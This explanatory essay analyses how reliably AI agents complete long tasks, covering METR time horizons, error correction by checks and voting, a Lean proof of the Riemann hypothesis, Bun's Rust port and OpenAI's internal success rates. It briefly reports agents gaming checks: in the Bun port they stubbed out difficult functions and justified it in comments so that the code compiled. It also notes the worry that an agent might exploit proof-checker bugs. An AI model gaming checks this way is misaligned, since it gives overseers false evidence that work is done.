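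Some results for the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, suggested a rising risk. The intervals lay entirely below 2 for all five such models on the original tasks and for nine out of ten on the enlarged set.

The second result is fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten intervals lay entirely below 2. With only the tasks whose times METR had estimated, none of the six usable intervals did. Zhao suggests that the mix of tasks or errors in the human times might explain this, but hasn't established either.

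Even the result for the original tasks depends on several conditions that the data can't confirm:

- **Independent runs.** Two runs of a task must not succeed or fail together for reasons other than its difficulty. A server fault that spoiled several runs at once would make the risk seem to rise. Zhao therefore also compared only runs launched at different times. All five intervals for the original tasks stayed below 2, as did three of the five available for the enlarged set.
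- **The same spread of difficulty at every length.** If METR's long tasks vary more in difficulty than its short ones, the comparison can mislead in either direction.
- **No selective repetition.** METR must not have repeated some tasks more often because of how the runs turned out.
- **The right curve.** METR's formula has to describe the overall success rates correctly.

Random errors in the human times would probably work against Zhao's finding, by making a rising risk harder to detect.

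Interpreting *k* as a change in risk *during* a task also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer task. METR's tasks can't test this, because no task appears at two lengths. An eight-hour task may be a different kind of work, and its first hour may not be as safe as a one-hour task. A *k* above 1 would then mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than the time humans need increases.

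### Does human time measure difficulty?

The horizon measures ability only to the extent that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian examined this link by applying item-response theory to METR's results. This method, which comes from exam design, estimates how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming a straight line.

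METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than a straight line did.

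The models in the table above crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. Some of the growth in horizons during those two years may therefore have required less improvement than it appears to. If so, doublings since then would represent more progress than most of the earlier ones.

The flat stretch also makes 80% horizons that fall inside it imprecise, such as the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for an agent, a tiny change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one length to the other.

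Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. In a February 2026 analysis that Zhao summarises, Jonas Moss distinguishes the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. The two can differ a lot, and accounting for the variation in difficulty changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. A user with one particular job in mind may care about neither figure, since an agent can always solve one week-long job and never solve another.

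Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as researchers add longer tasks. Zhao proposes an experiment to test whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Researchers would cut one long task off at several points, so that each shorter version is the beginning of the longer ones, and run every version many times. They could also plant errors in some runs to separate the effect of task difficulty from the effects of self-conditioning and the agent's ability to recover.

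## How checking and recovery stop errors from accumulating

The formula *p*^*n* assumes that every mistake stays in the work. If a check catches mistakes and the agent redoes those steps, only the mistakes the check misses can make the task fail, and those may be a small fraction of all the mistakes the agent makes.

### Rejecting a step and trying again

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability ε, and a check catches a share *d* of the wrong results and never rejects correct ones. After a rejection, the agent tries again from the same starting point with the same chance of success. Retries use no extra resources.

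An attempt is correct and passes the check with probability 1 − ε. It is wrong but still passes with probability ε(1 − *d*). The remaining attempts, a share ε*d*, fail the check, and the agent replaces them. The error rate among finished steps is therefore ε(1 − *d*)/(1 − ε*d*). The table uses ε = 1%.

| Share of errors the check catches | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
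|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches 90% of errors cuts the error rate per step to about a tenth, so the agent can complete a chain of steps ten times as long at the same success rate. This adds very little work, because the agent repeats fewer than one step in 100.

If the check also rejects one correct result in five at random, success over 100 steps falls only from 90% to 88%, but the agent needs about 1.26 attempts per step. A check that always rejects the correct answer to a particular step does more harm, because the agent can pass only by getting that step wrong.

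Checking during a task can save a lot of work. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step job. If a perfect check at the end can't locate the mistake, the agent must start over after each failure and would need an average of 2.7 full runs, or about 270 steps, to pass. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it would need about 111 steps on average. For a 1,000-step job checked only at the end, it would need about 23,000 full runs.

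All these figures assume that retries are independent. If the agent's errors all fall on steps that it gets wrong every time, success over 100 steps stays at 37%. A test suite that gives the same verdict each time would leave the agent stuck at most of these steps, so the user could at least see that it needs help. A language-model judge whose verdicts vary is more dangerous. If it catches the mistake 90% of the time and the agent submits the same wrong answer 20 times, the judge has an 88% chance of accepting it at least once.

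The check can also miss the same errors the agent misses. An agent that misreads a request and then writes its own tests will probably write tests that confirm the misreading. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same errors.

### Majority votes

When nothing can check a step directly, the agent can do it three times and take the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong. In the worst case, where wrong attempts always agree, the chance of a wrong vote is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. Over 1,000 steps, voting raises the success rate from under 0.01% to about 74%, for three times the work.

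Shared errors also make majority voting less reliable. If all three attempts fail together on one step in 1,000, and otherwise fail independently 0.9% of the time, each attempt is still about 99% accurate. But the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right drops from 74% to 29%.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts in 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He considered computing machines and nervous systems, where the part that takes a majority vote among redundant signals can also fail. He found that majority votes among three signals can keep errors under control only if each voting part fails less than one time in six. His design carried each signal on a bundle of lines and restored agreement among them after every operation, so that errors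 could not build up. The problem is easier for language-model agents because ordinary software can count their votes almost perfectly.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

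They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It got around one move in 1,000 wrong, so without error correction it would probably have failed within the first few thousand moves.

Their system, MAKER, sent the model a separate request for each move. Each request contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next request. The model never saw any moves before the previous one, so a record of past mistakes could not lead it to make new ones.

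For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability *p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). At 99% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one error in 970,000 steps, and requiring a lead of four results in about one in 96 million.

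Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by the same factor, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. An agent with 99% step accuracy needs a lead of three for a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The researchers used a lead of three.

The steps have to be small for this to work. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves seldom match when each contains its own errors. If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, the paper's cost formula implies that asking for 10,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

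Before counting votes, MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model's reasoning had probably gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when software tried to repair badly formatted answers, and less often when it discarded them. Such answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced shared errors.

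MAKER solved the puzzle without a single wrong move. The hardest step, 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In two of the competing answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move. These answers described the resulting position differently, so their votes counted separately, which helped the correct answer. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move, but MAKER checked only the format of answers and relied on voting to catch other errors.

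The run needed more than three million answers. The shortest in the first round had 256 tokens, so the total output was probably at least 800 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

The researchers supplied the plan. Every request contained the same two rules: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. An ordinary program could follow those rules almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept both objections but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. They add that models usually suggest this strategy themselves when nobody gives them one.

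In a smaller experiment, agents split multiplication problems into parts and voted on how to split them. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. Multiplication is still very different from real projects, in which the steps differ from one another and two good answers may not match word for word. MAKER shows that a large number of steps is not in itself an obstacle once someone has found steps that a model usually gets right and whose answers software can compare.

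### Seventeen million lines of proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case because nobody had a plan to hand over at the start. Its first version was about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unrepaired error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts.

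Proofs in Lean can be this long because its kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic, checks every inference. Mathematicians had already used this kind of software on the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

A proof can still pass the kernel and fail to prove what its author says it does. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends extra tests for Lean code written by AI. The Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, applied them to the Riemann proof within a day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, lists four findings:

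- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one, according to experts in Lean and number theory.
- The code compiles, and dozens of people got the same proof file from it.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two separate comparison programs.
- Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accept the proof.

A Lean proof can also depend on a hidden assumption, because Lean lets authors add their own axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. A rebuild on a computer with no network connection also reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly.

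The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a burst of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without being asked.

If a proof must pass several checkers, a false one gets through only if all of them wrongly accept it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that proof-checking kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug.

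Two of the checkers also come with proofs of their own reliability. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent if set theory is consistent. Faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another language.

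People made the important decisions at the start and end of the project. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then went well beyond him. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he had only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved. At the end, the proof had to match a statement that people had written and vetted.

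With a check this strong, a person can direct work that he could not have verified himself, though he may still not understand it. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the proof was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet.

### A million lines of code in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude.

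The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that code that compiled and looked plausible would release the same memory twice.

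Once the code was translated, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through before moving on to Bun's tests. The tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and after 11 days every test passed on all platforms.

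Some agents found ways around the checks. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying the change. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally dealt with errors by changing the instructions that had produced them instead of correcting the code himself.

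Sumner also decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, so that his team would recognise the result. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read much of the new code alongside the original, and confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the new version.

The port still introduced 19 known faults, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests had not covered projects large enough to reach that limit. Sumner's team could repair such faults as they appeared, whereas a single invalid step would have left the Riemann proof incomplete.

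The new version also fixed 128 old bugs. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. Sumner says the new version is already in everyday use, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Auditing every stage

Neither project shows how much the checking contributed, because nobody repeated the work without it. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this by running the same model with and without a harness that audits each stage.

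Their harness gives the model three roles. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires and picks the next piece of work. An executor does that piece, starting with a fresh context each time. An auditor then inspects the actual files, programs or screen, with read-only access and without seeing the executor's reasoning. The manager marks something as finished only if the auditor has found evidence that it is.

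| Test and model | Without the harness | With it | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (mixed screen and command-line work), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |

The OSWorld comparison is less fair than the others because the harness could use the command line as well as the screen, while the published baseline took one screen action at a time. All three comparisons also change planning, memory and auditing together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from auditing. Auditing used 19% to 38% of the harness's tokens.

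Results on 17 game-related tasks suggest that the harness mostly prevents near-total failures. It raised Qwen's scores on six of them from almost zero to between 0.30 and 0.92 out of 1. Six of Qwen's other eleven scores fell, mostly by a little. The harness tripled Qwen's token use on these tasks but reduced Claude Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because a stronger model needs fewer repairs.

Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks. An auditor can flag a wrong answer, but another attempt won't help if the executor can't find the right one.

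### Models checking their own work

In these tests the auditor was usually the same model as the executor, so a model can catch its own mistakes when it starts afresh and can inspect the results. It does worse when it only rereads its answer. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning without outside information.

Part of the reason is that an accurate model has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and then reviews them all. If it corrects 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, it gains 3 percentage points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The more accurate the model is, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before review does more harm than good. At 99% accuracy, a model that repairs half of its mistakes becomes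 less accurate overall if it spoils more than about one right answer in 200. Revising only the work that fails a test avoids most of this loss, because the model leaves most of its right answers alone.

A model may also detect that something is wrong without finding the mistake. In one MAKER answer, GPT-4.1 mini had to find the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk, but it listed three. It flagged the contradiction and rechecked its list, but kept trying to move a disk from underneath the smallest one. It then concluded that the instructions were ambiguous and chose an illegal move. This was a small model from 2025, and newer ones would rarely fail at such a simple puzzle. But Wu and colleagues observed a similar failure, in which models detected their own errors and then repeated them.

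Sumner separated writing from reviewing because he thinks a model, like a person, is biased towards accepting its own work. Separation helps only with mistakes that come from the first attempt's context, not with gaps in the model's knowledge, which every copy of the model shares.

### Where checks stop helping

Steps with no check soon account for most of the remaining risk. If each step in a 100-step job has a 1% chance of error, ten steps have no check, and the checks on the other 90 catch 90% of errors, the job succeeds 83% of the time. If those checks caught every error, the success rate would rise only to 90%.

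Checks on individual steps don't catch a mistake in the goal or the plan. MAKER's strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would have moved the whole stack to the wrong peg, even if every vote on the more than two million moves had been correct. To catch such a mistake, someone has to check the plan separately, as the experts did when they vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

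Retrying also requires an action that the agent can undo. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to photograph the errors in a spreadsheet and then repair them. Without the harness, it started the repair before it had all the pictures, and after that no check could recover the original state. With the harness, the missing pictures stayed on a list and the agent took them first. A check that runs after the shop has sent two parcels can also only report the problem. Before actions like these, the agent has to have its plan checked or practise on a copy.

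A check can cost more than it saves. It prevents an error with probability ε*d*, so at an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, it is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than about 111 times as much as the check. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, that threshold rises to about 1,111 times. Automatic tests are often cheap enough to meet it, but human review usually isn't. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the twenty steps in the payment upgrade would need more than three hours, and might do better to check only the plan and the steps that touch customers' money.

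## Agents in real work

The tasks people give agents at work are often vaguer and harder to score than benchmark tasks, so they are a harder test of whether task type and length explain how agents perform. The fullest figures on such work come from OpenAI, which has tracked how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them.

### How OpenAI counts success

OpenAI published two sets of figures, in September 2026 and on 18 November, on requests that researchers made to coding agents during their normal work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and grouped the tasks by that estimate.

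In September, OpenAI used another agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the judge counts 46 successes and 54 failures, and can't decide about 50 more tasks. The reported success rate is 46%, but the rate across all 150 tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The judge can probably decide most easily when the work leaves a clear trace, such as a program that runs or crashes, so the tasks included in the reported rate may be easier to check than the average request.

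The September figures included tasks that succeeded with human help. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI updated its method for November, and the new headline figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

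| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4 to 8 hours, if the risk of failure were constant | 5% | 21% |

Agents fail more often on the longer tasks, but success falls more slowly with length than the half-life model predicts. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, which is how the last row was calculated. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the slower decline. Researchers would also produce it if they handed over a day's work only when they expected the agent to manage it.

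Agents remain far from the first nine, a 90% success rate. A 46% success rate is about 0.27 of a nine, and even the best rate OpenAI reports for any kind of work, 79%, is about 0.7. The company nevertheless announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These success rates are compatible with the announcement because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition includes no minimum success rate.

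### Better agents or better delegation

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. Its September figures show how this could happen. Between January and August, researchers used agents more for every category of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, where agents succeed more often than at most other work.

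A change in the mix of tasks can by itself raise the average success rate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of one kind of coding task, and neither rate changes. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the work, and that kind of coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30% to 47%.

Changes in what researchers delegated may also have made the improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents more high-level work, and people who trust an agent more will probably try it on harder problems of the same length. To separate these effects, OpenAI could give October's agents a sample of March's requests, with the code as it stood in March.

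### Communication above code

OpenAI also reported how often agents succeeded without help on each kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for the broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments. In the table, "inference and serving code" means the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The last column roughly applies the earlier definition of a check and does not come from OpenAI.

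| Kind of work | Success without help | Could software check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | In part: logs show a crash, but not every subtle fault |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | In part: the person can try the answer |
| Communication | 69% | Mostly not |
| Analysis | 58% | In part: the arithmetic, but not the interpretation |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Largely: tests |
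| Launching training runs | 35% | In part: the run starts or fails, but bad settings may show up later |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | In part: the environment runs, but may measure the wrong thing |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | Largely: tests and speed measurements |

The order of success rates is close to the reverse of what we would expect if verifiability alone determined success, with communication toward the top and serving code toward the bottom.

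The way OpenAI judges success may account for some of this. When serving code is wrong, it crashes, runs slowly or fails a test. When a summary of an experiment leaves out the most important result, the researcher may not notice, so the task looks like a success. A high success rate on work that is hard to check can therefore mean that agents do it well or that their mistakes go unnoticed. Someone who knew the experiments would have to grade a sample of the summaries to find out which.

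The kinds of work also differ in length and in how many things have to go right. Answering a question about an internal tool might take a person ten minutes, while a change to serving code might take days and has to work with much other software. Monitoring is mostly reading, so one misjudgment needn't affect the next. Launching a run requires a series of correct settings, and one wrong setting can stop it. The published breakdown doesn't compare tasks of equal length, so length could explain much of how the kinds of work rank.

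Training data probably matters too. A company's serving software is private, so there is little public code like it for models to learn from, whereas a progress report inside OpenAI resembles progress reports elsewhere.

These figures don't contradict the more careful form of Karpathy's argument, that agents *improve* fastest where software can score them. They cover a single period, from 1 August to 18 October, so they don't measure improvement. But they are evidence against using verifiability as a simple guide to what to delegate today. By OpenAI's measure, a manager who gave an agent the serving code and kept the status reports, because only the code has tests, would have chosen badly.

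### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The same internal data look much less impressive when the required success rate is higher. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those inside Google on tasks of about nine minutes. Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

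Naam compares these with the 80% horizons expected from benchmarks. METR hasn't measured those for all the newest models, so Naam predicts them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the index. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high.

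Naam concludes from this that benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. Hanania used this argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to answer a critic who had extrapolated such charts to predict that AI would soon transform the world.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so horizons at work would reach the predicted length in about 18 months if they doubled every 3.6 months, the recent pace on METR's tasks. Naam's more important claim is therefore that work horizons are growing much more slowly. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon fell further behind the extrapolations between June and October.

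OpenAI's two length groups allow a rough check. If the typical lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's curve to the success rates gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

So the same figures can show fast progress at one success rate and very little at another. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's rates upwards. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the rates. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. Data on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate than two points that are both well above two hours.

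Naam made the adjustment because some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. Like broken tests in a benchmark, these problems matter most at high success rates. If one request in ten were impossible to complete, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to October's figures, raising the required success rate from 80% to 89% would alone cut the horizon to a little over a third of its length. Naam tested the effect of uncertainty in the adjustment and found that it hardly changes the main conclusions.

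### Why the gap is so large

Naam accepts that the gap exists partly because experts work faster than the people METR timed. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people who were new to each project, but an OpenAI researcher usually knows the project already. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applies here, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take the people METR timed between 80 minutes and nearly five hours.

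This reply depends on OpenAI's estimates being for someone who already knows the project. If they are for a capable newcomer, less correction is needed. Naam allows for a tenfold difference and points out that the gap is larger than that. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three for OpenAI and about four for Google.

A stricter standard of success could explain the rest of the gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers* reports that in METR's study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval, a factor of six. Multiplied by a tenfold difference in speed, that would more than close the gap at both companies. However, the two factors may overlap, and the factor of six comes from a 2025 model at 50%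 success, so it may not apply to current agents at 80%.

The success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count. If people still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded at more than 70% of such tasks, with or without help. Agents probably need less help now than in the summer, and the method has changed, so the real figure may well be lower. But an agent that needs one correction in a day's work is useful to a researcher, and the headline figures still count it as a failure.

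Anthropic uses a different internal measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". That share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) adds that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Claude's 26% is a share of work and OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

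Researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the internal horizons either way. If people give agents only the jobs they expect to go well, agents would do worse on a random sample of the company's work, and the true horizon would be shorter than Naam's. But a researcher loses little when an attempt fails, so people may also try agents on half-formed ideas or unexplained bugs that would never go into a benchmark, which would make the internal horizon too short.

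The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. The last measured point on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the increase from 15 times to 33 times depends on a rule of thumb about index scores.

The replies make it plausible that METR and the companies are assessing similar abilities but measuring time differently and applying different standards. They don't make METR's hours a good guide for deciding what to delegate. A researcher who wants a task done correctly and without supervision four times out of five should still delegate tasks that would take the researcher minutes, at least for an average request.

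### Professional work elsewhere

There is less evidence from outside the AI companies, but it has the advantage that the people who set the standard did not build the models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the institute judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

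That 65% score is the share of a marking scheme that the models satisfied, not the share of tasks they finished. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each with an independent probability of 65%, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Requirements are seldom independent, and a design that misses one may need only a small correction, but models can still have a high average score while finishing very few tasks. The institute's earlier attempt went worse. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task.

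The choice between partial and full credit makes a large difference to technical questions too. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 sets of questions about 11 real software projects, such as exactly what a mail server does when the machine it is contacting doesn't respond. Professional engineers wrote the questions and deliberately left some details unspecified, and an agent has to run the software to find the answers. The best models passed 30% when an answer had to satisfy every item on the marking scheme. These results are from early 2026, and current models would probably do better. Agents inside OpenAI succeed at 72% of technical questions, but everyday questions are probably easier and their answers judged more leniently.

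In METR's study of maintainers, the acceptance rate across models was about 24 percentage points below the test score. It also rose more slowly, gaining 9.6 fewer points a year. METR is less confident in the difference in speed than in the gap. If that difference holds up, quality that tests don't measure improves along with test scores, but more slowly.

Agents do much better when their work can be checked against existing software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which research groups and OpenAI repaired or rewrote ageing programs. One group used agents to rebuild STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches short fragments of genetic sequence to their places in a genome. The group ran the old and new versions on 10,000 yeast fragments and compared the locations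 and several other details in the results. The two versions agreed on 99.815% of fragments read from one end and 99.883% of those read from both.

That is between two and three nines of agreement, far higher than any success rate in OpenAI's figures, although it counts fragments rather than whole jobs. Whether it is good enough depends on the use. In a dataset of 20 million fragments read from one end, the two versions would disagree on about 37,000. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal mistakes that the new program copied from the old one.

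Another group combined 15 quality-control programs into one, cutting the processing time for a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably tell whether the results were scientifically correct. People wrote less code and spent more time checking it.

### Working with agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices.

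Arithmetic explains some of this enthusiasm. If a researcher can recognise a bad result, delegating a task saves time on average when the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the researcher would take to do the task. For a three-hour task that takes 15 minutes to check, the threshold is about 8%. At 46% success, the researcher spends an average of 1.9 hours per task, including redoing the failures, instead of three. If checking takes an hour and a half, the threshold is 50%, and using the same agent takes slightly longer on average than doing the task without it.

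Checking can easily take that long. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", which people had to review closely before using it on a larger scale. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. The calculation above assumes that the researcher catches such mistakes. A mistake that gets into a training run could waste more than many successful tasks save.

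People also get more from unreliable agents by running several at once. By October, an average OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. At busy times, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16. These figures don't measure how much the agents produced, and a person who starts more jobs has more results to check.

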